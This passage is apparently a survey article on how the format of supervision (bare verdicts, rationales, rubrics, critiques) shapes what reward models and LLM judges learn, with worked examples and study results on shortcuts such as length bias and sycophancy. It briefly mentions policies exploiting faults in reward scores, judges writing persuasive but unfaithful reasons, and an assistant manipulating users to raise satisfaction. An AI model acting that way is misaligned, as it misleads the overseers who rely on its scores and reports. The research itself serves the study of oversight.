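# How the format of supervision shapes what an overseer model learns to do

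## Overseer models and the four forms of supervision

An overseer model, or overseer, is a model trained to evaluate the outputs of another model, called the policy. In most current work both are language models. The policy writes an answer, a program or a plan, and the overseer scores it, compares it with an alternative or points out its faults. A reward model is an overseer that returns a number used as the reward in training the policy. A judge is an overseer that is a language model and writes its evaluation as text. The verdict is the outcome of an evaluation on its own, which may be a preference, a score, or a pass or fail. Overseers learn from examples of evaluation, which may contain only a verdict or much more. Which parts of an overseer's work training can correct depends on what the examples contain and how much of it the training uses.

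### Why train a model to evaluate another

Some tasks need no overseer, because a program can compare the answer to a sum with the known answer or run code against tests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such tasks with writing an engaging story, where no rule can easily verify creativity, pace or plot. People can judge a story, but slowly. For the paper's dataset of human preferences, more than 6,400 annotators compared about 40,000 pairs of responses. The team then trained several policies, one of them for 430 steps with 64 prompts a step and four responses to each prompt, which made about 110,000 responses to score in a single run.

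Besides the problem of speed, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, may work outside its reviewer's expertise. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes people struggling with the volume and complexity of what models produce, and lists models that critique other models' code among the proposed remedies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers improving the human judges instead, through more careful selection and training, better interfaces or structured deliberation. It concludes that for tasks with no clear-cut answer, these measures will probably not suffice because human judgement is limited.

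During training, an overseer scores the policy's responses, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. After training, the overseer can check what the policy produces. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys both uses, and the later checks it covers include picking the best of several candidate responses and sending a response back for correction. Monitoring is another such check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the model's full sequence of actions.

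When an overseer scores a policy during training, the policy changes in response and can learn to exploit faults in the scores. In later checks, the overseer's evaluation often goes to a person, who has to decide whether to trust it.

### How an overseer learns

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model example outputs and adjusts it to make each word in them more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own outputs, assigns each a reward, and makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, often by supervised fine-tuning.

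Developers mix these methods. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, sampled three judgments of each comparison from OpenAI's GPT-4o and five from the smaller open model Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned their own judges on the best judgments, which is partly distillation. They then trained the judges on pairs of better and worse judgments using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

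Much recent work on judges uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several judgments of the same comparison, say eight, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four judgments reach the right verdict and earn 1, and the other four earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The right judgments then score +1 and become more probable, while the wrong ones score −1 and become less probable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as applying a judgment's score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. Bad reasons that happen to precede a right verdict are therefore reinforced as much as good ones.

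### One pair of responses, four formats

Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks a model for a notice of at most 100 words telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Response A has a heading and neat bullets and runs to 120 words. Response B is a plain paragraph of 90 words. Both give the day, the hours and a number to call. B is better because it keeps to the word limit. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators should also favour B, since instruction following takes priority over readable formatting.

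The verdict-only label for this pair is "B is better". It could also be a number, such as 2 on the HelpSteer3 scale, which runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or a fail for A and a pass for B. The label doesn't include the reason for the verdict, so it fits "prefer the response that keeps to the limit", but also "prefer the shorter response", "prefer the one without bullets" and "prefer whichever comes second". If one of these other features keeps predicting the verdict across the training data without being what makes the verdict right, it is a shortcut. A shortcut can also favour the worse response. If annotators mostly favour tidy responses, perhaps because care over layout and care over content tend to go together, tidiness predicts their verdicts, and an overseer that relies on it will pick A.

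A rationale is text that gives the reasons for a verdict. Here it might read: "B is better. The user set a limit of 100 words, and B has 90 while A has 120. A is easier to scan, but the user did not ask for bullets." For a human reader, this immediately rules out the other explanations for the verdict.

Two models can reach the same verdict for very different reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the notice. A user wants advertisements with a "count limit 100", and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both pick the response that the human expert picked. Grading only the verdict would give them the same mark. But o3's reasons include that the other response breaks the limit and never names the product, while o3-mini's include that the chosen response has a label describing it as under 100 characters and that its emoji add appeal.

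A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, sometimes weighted, against which an overseer checks an output. For the notice it could look like this, with 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it misses:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the day, the hours and a number to call | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy to scan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 4 | 8 |

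The total follows the rubric reward formula in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which multiplies the score on each criterion by its weight and adds up the products. Weights can be negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubric items in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing models, each with a criterion, a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether the response met the criterion.

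Without the first row of the table, A would win 4 to 3. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns of this weakness in rubrics. A rubric makes implicit standards explicit, but if it omits an important requirement, the final reward can be misleading even when the accompanying feedback is fluent.

A critique is free-form text that names specific faults or merits in an output, with or without a verdict, as in this example: "A is clearly laid out, but at 120 words it is over the limit. The last two bullets repeat the hours from the first, and without them the notice would fit. B covers everything in 90 words, though the phone number is easy to miss at the end of the paragraph." This critique gives no verdict, but unlike the rationale above, it identifies where A goes wrong and how to repair it. Shan and Shao describe free-text critiques as expressive but difficult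 to reduce to a number, and yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse.

The literature uses these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Many papers use "critique" for anything a judge writes before its verdict, including text that is plainly a rationale.

### Three things that "format" can mean

Saying that an overseer was "trained on rationales" can mean that annotators wrote reasons, that the overseer writes reasons, or that the training objective scores reasons. Often only some of these are true of a given system, and much confusion in discussions of judges comes from conflating them.

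HelpSteer3 shows how far apart they can be. Annotators rated each response on five axes, ticked boxes for particular faults (one of them for missing a specific requirement of the prompt), justified the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, recorded a preference and justified that too. From the preference data Wang and colleagues trained two sorts of overseer. One is a reward model that outputs a number, with a loss that pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. The other is a judge that writes an analysis of each response, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. With the weights that the team chose, the judge's reward for a pair is

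R = −100·F − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p₃ − g₃|

F is 1 if the output breaks the required layout and 0 otherwise. The p terms are the judge's two helpfulness scores and its ranking, and the g terms are the corresponding human values. If the annotators gave the water notices 3 and 4, with a ranking of 5 ("Response 2 is better"), and the judge outputs 3, 5 and 5, its reward is −1. No term in the formula refers to the analysis, so the reward is the same whether the analysis counted the words or praised B's friendly tone.

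This is a verdict-only reward, meaning that it depends on the judge's final verdict and not on the reasons the judge wrote (though here there is also a penalty for layout). Sun and colleagues state the consequence formally. Let π(r, v) be the probability that the judge writes rationale r and then verdict v, and let v* be the right verdict. If the reward is 1 for v* and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the sum of π(r, v*) over every rationale r, which equals π(v*), the probability of a right verdict. Two judges that are right equally often therefore earn the same average reward, however different their reasons.

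A reward for correct verdicts also affects the reasons a judge gives. The judge writes its reasons before its verdict, so training reinforces reasons that tend to lead to the right verdict. But the reward cannot favor one rationale over another when both lead to the right verdict equally often.

The HelpSteer3 annotations have since served several projects, which makes it easy to hold the first sense of "format" fixed and watch the other two vary:

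| Overseer | What it outputs | What the loss or reward checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*: reward model | A number for each response | Whether the preferred response has the higher number |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*: judge | An analysis, two scores and a ranking | The scores, the ranking and the layout |
| Wang and colleagues, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | A list of reasons and a verdict | The verdict, and how well the reasons match the annotators' |
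| Sun and colleagues | A rationale and a verdict | The verdict first, then a quality score for the rationale that uses no human reasons |

In supervised fine-tuning on written judgments, the loss covers every word, so a sixty-word rationale counts far more than the one-word verdict. This trains the judge to imitate the wording of the annotator or stronger model, but it doesn't necessarily change whatever produces the verdict.

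### Faithful, plausible and persuasive

A judge's reasons can therefore be good in one respect and poor in another. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. It is plausible if people find it a good reason for the verdict, whether or not it produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that these two should be kept separate and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A rationale is persuasive if it makes a reader accept the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. This effect on the reader deserves its own word, although some authors use "persuasiveness" to mean plausibility. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people working with an AI adviser more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

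A judge might learn to pick the shorter response, whatever the request. Given the two notices, it would pick B and write that B respects the 100-word limit. This rationale is plausible, and most readers would have given the same one, but it is not faithful, because the judge picked B for being shorter. It would still pick B if the manager asked for at least 100 words. Tests of faithfulness often use small changes to the request like this one.

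B is now the wrong choice. Suppose the judge defends it with a long, confident paragraph about how concise and direct B is. The paragraph is not plausible to anyone who remembers that the request required a long text. A hurried reader may still accept the verdict, which makes the paragraph persuasive. It is also fairly faithful, because the judge did choose B for being short.

Persuasive text matters most where a person relies on the overseer. In *CoRA*, a study of models that explain their answers to multiple-choice questions, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that users may find an error hard to recognise when it comes with a persuasive rationale and high confidence. Training on human reasons does not remove the danger. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. They argue that such training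 favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. A judge model writes both the reasons and the verdict, which ties the two more closely, but how much more closely needs to be tested.

Do bare verdicts teach overseers shortcuts that rationales, rubrics or critiques would prevent? And when developers train an overseer on reasons, does it learn to judge by those reasons or only to write convincing ones?

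## Verdict-only labels and the shortcuts they leave open

A verdict-only label on a single pair, such as the two notices about the water, is consistent with many explanations of why one response is better. A large dataset rules out most of them, because few features besides quality predict the better response every time. But some predict it most of the time. If the model relies on one of these, the training loss determines how strongly training still pushes it to learn something better.

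### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual loss for training reward models on such pairs builds on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it as

L(r) = (1/N) · Σ −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, and y⁻ is the one the annotator rejected. The reward model is r, and the sum runs over all N pairs. The margin, m, is the reward for y⁺ minus the reward for y⁻. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns the margin into the model's estimate of the probability that y⁺ is the better response. The loss for each pair is −ln of that probability, so it is small when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The loss is 0.049 for a margin of 3, 3.049 for a margin of −3, and 0.693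 for a margin of 0, where the model considers both responses equally likely to be better.

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards or changing the reason for the difference does not affect the result.

### A length rule on 1,000 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. A careful check of the content would find the better response in every one, and the shorter response is the better one in 900. An untrained reward model that gives both responses the same reward has an average loss of 0.693. Now let it learn a rule that uses length alone and gives the shorter response a reward m points higher. The average loss becomes

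0.9 · (−ln σ(m)) + 0.1 · (−ln σ(−m))

The average loss is lowest when σ(m) equals 0.9, the share of pairs in which the rule is right. At that point, m is about 2.2 and the loss is about 0.325. The loss has therefore fallen by more than half before the model has compared the content of any two responses.

| | Pairs | Margin | Loss per pair | Remaining push per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter response is better | 900 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
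| Longer response is better | 100 | −2.2 | 2.303 | 0.9 |

The last column is 1 − σ(m), the slope of the loss, which sets how strongly a pair pushes its own margin upward at the next update. Before training, it is 0.5 for every pair, or 500 in total. Under the length rule the total is 180, half from the 900 pairs that fit the rule and half from the 100 exceptions. The model can lower the loss on the 900 as well by rewarding shortness more as by checking content, so only the 100 exceptions push it to learn something other than length.

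A content check would still reduce the loss, to an average of 0.007 if it produced a margin of 5 on every pair. A model trained on these labels could therefore learn the length rule but doesn't have to. A model that uses the length rule could also remove its remaining loss by memorising the 100 exceptions. It would then be right on all its training pairs, on about 90% of new pairs from the same source, and on half of the pairs from a source where length and quality are unrelated.

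### Shortcuts in trained reward models

Something like this memorising does happen. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. For every pair, they took the average probability of a right verdict when the pair was in the training data and subtracted the average when it was not. A large difference means the model gets the pair right only after seeing it. They did this for two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000), and looked for features that predicted the difference.

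In these datasets, the heuristic was to prefer longer and more complex responses. The models tended to judge unseen pairs correctly when the chosen response was the longer one, but had to memorise the verdict when it was the shorter one. An automated search for features in PRISM also found that the chosen response in the most heavily memorised pairs was brief, sometimes a single word. As with short answers, the models memorised pairs in which the better response refused the request, while they generalised easily to pairs in which it complied.

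The identity of the model that wrote a response was another strong predictor. PRISM has responses from 21 language models, and although the reward models never received their names, they picked up differences in style and scored some models' responses above others. This pattern matched human preferences on average, but when annotators preferred the response of a usually weaker model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. In Community, all the candidates for a prompt come from one model, so this cue was not available. There the reward models memorised pairs from users with at most secondary schooling, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

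Verhoeven and colleagues present these results as associations, since they did not alter the features. A more direct test changes one feature and leaves the rest of the response alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, keeps traces of the rewriting from counting as part of the effect. The team had 100 such pairs for each feature, with three human judgments of each pair.

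Four reward models, all trained on the same open collection of preference data, gave the higher reward to the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and to the longer version in 60.1%. These rates alone do not show a fault, because people may have the same preferences. They did prefer structure, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across all five features.

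The team also examined 2,500 examples of the training data for imbalances that could have taught these habits. When only one of two responses used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Both are far from the 90% in the worked example. On such pairs, a rule based only on lists could lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.644, while a rule based only on jargon could lower it only to 0.689. Yet jargon was among the features on which the models differed most from people. Either the models amplify weak patterns in the labels, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, or part of the bias has another source, perhaps the underlying language model or features that occur together with jargon.

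The direction of a bias can also change. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong. To test for length bias, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of about 170, and a verbose version of the correct answer of nearly 480. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or verbose. The oldest model was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but did well when the correct one was verbose. Several of the newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

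The other tests in the study also hold correctness fixed:

| Change to the input | Result in the five reward models |
|---|---|
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Correct option moved to another position in the list | Deviations of 2 to 28% across positions |
| User suggests a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise gets right | Model sides with the user in 24 to 63% of cases |

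Fein and colleagues also found that the reward for a response correlated with how typical its wording was of a particular language model. The correlations were weak, averaging around 0.1, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss such faults, since the test data may contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that separate chosen from rejected responses, and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one of the six subsets, nine of the ten strongest features of rejected responses concerned length and formatting rather than wording. In the subset that tests precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

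### The same labels, read out differently

If bare verdicts were enough to produce shortcuts, two reward models trained with the same labels, loss and starting model should share them. Razin and colleagues compare two kinds that differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model multiplies a learned vector of weights by h, the vector of internal activations that the language model produces after reading the prompt x and response y. An implicit reward model, the kind DPO trains, adds no weights and computes its reward from the language model's own probabilities, as β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). This measures how much more probable the response has become under the trained model π than it was under the starting model π_ref, with β as a fixed scale.

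To see why this matters, consider one update on one pair. If the activations themselves stay fixed, the explicit reward of some other response, with activations h′, changes by

η · g · ⟨h′, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is the push from the table above, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A new response gains reward if its activations resemble those of the chosen response more than those of the rejected one. Since activations carry much of a text's meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response will usually gain along with it.

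The implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. Making one word more probable at some point in a text makes the alternatives less probable, so a paraphrase that uses one of them can lose reward when the original gains it. Under simplifying assumptions, including that each response is a single token, the paper proves that an implicit reward model never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens missing from its training data, while an explicit one can.

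The experiment that isolates this effect used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, in a handful of fixed wordings. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

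With ordinary preference data and six language models, the gap was smaller. Explicit reward models were more robust when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the responses, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to maths or code. The team also tested the rival explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. On a task about finding closed routes through a graph, their implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but generated none.

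Shortcut learning thus depends partly on which features a given design makes easy to learn. In the worked example, length was easier to learn than content, but the reverse can also be true.

### Verdicts on outcomes and verdicts on steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found an early example of such a reversal in mathematics, reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a reward model on solutions to GSM8K problems, each labeled only by whether its final answer was correct. After every step of a solution, the model predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They compared these predictions with human labels of whether the steps so far were right. The predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time and the model's own training labels only 77% of the time.

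Their explanation is that checking a step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. The model also helped find sound reasoning. When it picked the best of 96 solutions to each problem, 4.4% of the selected solutions with a correct final answer contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4% when solutions were selected by the most common final answer. With a reward model trained on the human step labels, the rate was 3.5%, but the human raters disagreed too often for the difference between 3.5% and 4.4% to mean much.

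Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In maths problems, wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer, so a verdict on the answer also covers nearly all of what a verdict on the steps would. In other fields, bad behaviour can help produce a good result. Their example is an assistant that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

Developers can also ask for a verdict on each step. This gives more labels per solution, but the format is the same, because each label still marks only right or wrong and gives no reason. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used step labels only up to the first mistake, to make it easy to identify what they add to an outcome label. For a correct solution they add nothing, since both kinds of label mean that every step is right. For an incorrect one, they add the location of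 the first mistake. A ten-step solution has two possible outcome labels but eleven possible sets of step labels, one for each possible location of the first mistake and one for no mistake. A rule such as "long solutions are usually wrong" may predict the outcome quite well but is of little use for locating the mistake.

Human step labels are expensive, so the controlled experiment replaced the annotators with a large reward model trained on such labels. This model labelled identical sets of solutions in two ways, with a verdict on each step or with one verdict on the whole solution. A third set of labels came from checking only the final answer. Small reward models trained on the step verdicts were the best at picking a correct solution out of 500, whatever the size of the training set. Those trained on the large model's verdicts on whole solutions came next, ahead of those trained on final-answer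 checks. The final-answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, so models trained on it learn to treat that reasoning as correct. Some of the apparent weakness of outcome verdicts therefore comes from checking only the final answer.

Newer work suggests that the 2022 result is less general than it looked. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) retrained two existing methods that derive step scores from outcome labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. With 197,000 training examples, the methods scored 45.3 and 41.5 out of 100, while the same language model, only prompted to act as a judge, scored 63.8. Difficulty seems to matter, since the two methods scored 63.6 and 56.8 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark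 but 34.3 and 30.3 on olympiad problems.

Yet outcome verdicts worked well when the model reasoned in writing first. Fan and colleagues had a judge write out its thoughts, then label each step, then predict the outcome, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. Training on 3,200 examples raised the score from 63.8 to 77.7. When the judge had to give its labels straight away, the same training added 0.7 points to a starting score of 47.5. The paper explains the gain with a lower bound on I, the information about the steps that the written reasoning must contain:

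I ≥ H(outcome | first reading) − H(error rate) − H(outcome | steps)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the model has read the solution but before it writes anything. The second is the entropy of a coin whose probability of landing heads equals the judge's error rate. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew whether each step was correct, and it is small in maths.

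A shortcut shrinks the first term. Suppose a first reading reveals only length, which predicts the verdict 90% of the time. The first term is then 0.325, the same as the loss of the length rule. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time also has a second term of 0.325, so the bound is zero, and the judge can reach 90% accuracy with reasoning that contains nothing about the steps. One of the models in the study may have learned such a shortcut, since its accuracy on outcomes rose quickly while its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined. Gains were also smaller for agents that use tools, where a task can fail because of something the agent never did, and no single step is clearly wrong.

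### Changing the data and keeping the verdicts

Correcting an imbalance in the data should weaken any shortcut that comes from it, even if every label remains a bare verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by taking training pairs in which neither response had much of a feature such as jargon, adding the feature to the rejected response, and keeping the original verdict. Further training on these new pairs reduced the models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose by about four or five points for structure and sycophancy, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did and the new pairs made them favour the features too little.

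*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, 2026) addresses the difficulty with the water notices, where length is irrelevant to some requests and central to others. The method trains a modified Bradley–Terry model on an augmented dataset to both reduce length bias and improve adherence to length instructions.

Another approach keeps the pairs as they are and changes how much each one counts. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the HelpSteer3 preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, weighting each pair. Before training, they used simple rules to make altered copies of each chosen response, with the same content but different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. During training, they measured how far the score margin between the two responses moved when a copy replaced the original, and whether the verdict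 flipped. They gave a pair less weight the more its margin depended on these surface features, down to a minimum of a tenth.

The effect was largest on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark on which surface features are a poor guide to quality. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one, while accuracy on the easy part barely changed. This is clear evidence that the format of the labels does not determine how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. The result is still modest in absolute terms, since guessing would score 50% and the smaller model only went from being misled by surface features to performing at chance.

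The timing of the measurement also mattered. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once before training and kept them fixed, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, below that of the model trained without weights. Weights calculated that early cannot identify the pairs that will teach the reward model a shortcut, because it has not learned one yet.

Fein and colleagues edited the finished reward models rather than the data. They averaged the activations for verbose answers and for concise answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that encodes length, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. This reduced the length bias whether a model favored long or short answers. Similar edits reduced the bias against uncertainty and, in several models, the bias toward certain answer positions. The method did not work for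 sycophancy, because any edit that made a model favor agreement less when the user was wrong also did so when the user was right.

All of these repairs except general data curation require someone to identify the feature first. The rules in *DynaCF* cover formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases, so they would not detect a reward model that had learned which recruitment wave an annotator belonged to.

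## Whether rationales make a model rely less on shortcuts

Most of the fixes described so far work only once someone has identified the shortcut. If training on rationales weakens shortcuts, it could also weaken those that nobody has noticed. An annotator who writes "B keeps to the 100-word limit" directs a model to the word limit, and doesn't need to know that the training data favour short responses.

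The most direct tests of this idea date from 2022 and 2023. They used text classifiers that were far weaker than current judges, and whose labels correspond to a judge's verdicts. Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other, and comparing them shows a good deal about when rationales help.

### From highlighted phrases to written reasons

A film review contains hundreds of words, and the label "positive" does not tell a learning algorithm which of them matter. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators should supply hints. One of the three highlighted the phrases in 1,800 reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, between eight and nine per review on average. The team then made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear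 classifier to be less confident about each copy than about the original:

y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

x is the original review, v is the copy, y is the label (+1 or −1), w contains the classifier's word weights, and μ is the required difference in confidence. Training allows some violations of the constraint but penalizes them. A classifier can satisfy the constraint only by giving weight to words in the highlighted phrases. Accuracy on new reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of four annotators, so the fair comparison is with a larger set of labels without highlighting. Zaidan and colleagues only conjecture that rationales are sometimes the better use of that time.

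SNLI has 570,000 pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right. SNLI was already notorious for such shortcuts when *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added a written explanation for every pair. In one pair, the premise has an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis has the adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation is that holding a stick takes a hand.

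Camburu and colleagues then trained a model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. About 7 of its first 100 explanations for test pairs were correct, while the same network trained to predict labels got 66 of the same 100 pairs right. A shortcut that predicts the label is therefore nearly useless for explaining it, which is the main argument for expecting rationales to help.

However, a model can learn to explain without changing how it chooses the label. The main model in *e-SNLI* chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its labels were 83.96% accurate, compared with 84.01% for the same design without explanations. Even when the label was correct, only about 35% of the explanations were correct.

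### A cue planted in 1,000 examples

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) deliberately created shortcuts. They fine-tuned the 2020 language model GPT-3 on four tasks with human-written rationales. The model decides whether a claim is true (CREAK), whether one sentence entails another (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC).

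For each task they selected 1,000 training examples in which a cue predicted the label perfectly. When the cue was length, all the examples with one label were long and all with the other were short. Other cues were a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters of similar texts, which a human reader would hardly notice. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where the cue is a weak predictor of the label.

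This is a harsher version of the length rule on 1,000 pairs, because it has no exceptions to discourage the model from using the cue. A model trained on labels alone can get its loss close to zero using only the cue. The other model also had to learn to write a rationale before each label.

Ludan and colleagues used two measures. The first, the accuracy drop, is how much less accurate a model is when trained on the skewed examples than when trained the same way on 1,000 ordinary ones, with both versions tested on ordinary examples. The second is the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue at test time, which is 1 if the predictions always follow the cue and 0 if they are unrelated to it. If the cue appears in half the examples and the model predicts each label half the time, a model that follows the cue in 75% of cases has a correlation of 0.5.

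These are the results for the largest version of GPT-3, averaged over the four cues:

| Task | Accuracy without a cue: labels only | Accuracy without a cue: with rationales | Drop with a cue: labels only | Drop with a cue: with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 20.3 points | 4.9 points |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 15.1 points | 6.0 points |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 11.2 points | 4.7 points |
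| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |

With rationales, the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue fell from 0.494 to 0.179 on e-SNLI and from 0.540 to 0.232 on CREAK. When there was no cue, rationales lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points on three of the tasks.

On ComVE that price cancelled the benefit, and the two models ended up equally accurate on average. ComVE is the closest of the four tasks to a judge's work, since the model compares two texts. But the model trained on labels had hardly picked up the cues there, which left little for rationales to correct. With 4,000 training examples instead of 1,000, and the present tense as the cue, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 81.6%, while the model trained on rationales scored 94.8%. (The larger runs also used one pass through the data instead of four, and a different learning rate.)

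Rationales did almost nothing against one cue, the "@" of a username in SBIC posts, which is the paper's opening example. Accuracy was 42.6% with labels alone and 38.3% with rationales, and predictions correlated strongly with the cue in both cases (0.991 and 0.915, respectively). The wording of the rationales may be part of the reason. Rationales for offensive posts tend to begin by stating what the post implies, while those for harmless posts can simply state that the post implies nothing offensive. The opening words then reveal the label, so a model can predict them from the "@" too.

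The two measures can also improve because a model has become worse. Ludan and colleagues repeated the experiment with BART-base, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3. On e-SNLI, rationales cut its accuracy drop from 30.6 points to 2.1 and its correlation with the cue from 0.791 to 0.411. But its accuracy without any cue also fell, from 85.6% to 46.2%. That is below the 50% it would have scored by guessing, so there was little accuracy left for a cue to reduce.

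Rationales helped larger models more. Averaged over all tasks and cues, they raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 and by 1.8 points for the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. When there was no cue, they lowered accuracy by 1.75 points for the largest and 13.2 points for the smallest. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models write poor rationales, which make their labels less accurate.

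Whether a human wrote the rationales mattered less. GPT-3 wrote rationales for the training examples, starting from ten human-written ones and given the correct label for each example. These raised accuracy under a cue by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human rationales. This is encouraging for training judges, because developers often use reasons written by a stronger model.

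### Shortcuts that were already in the data

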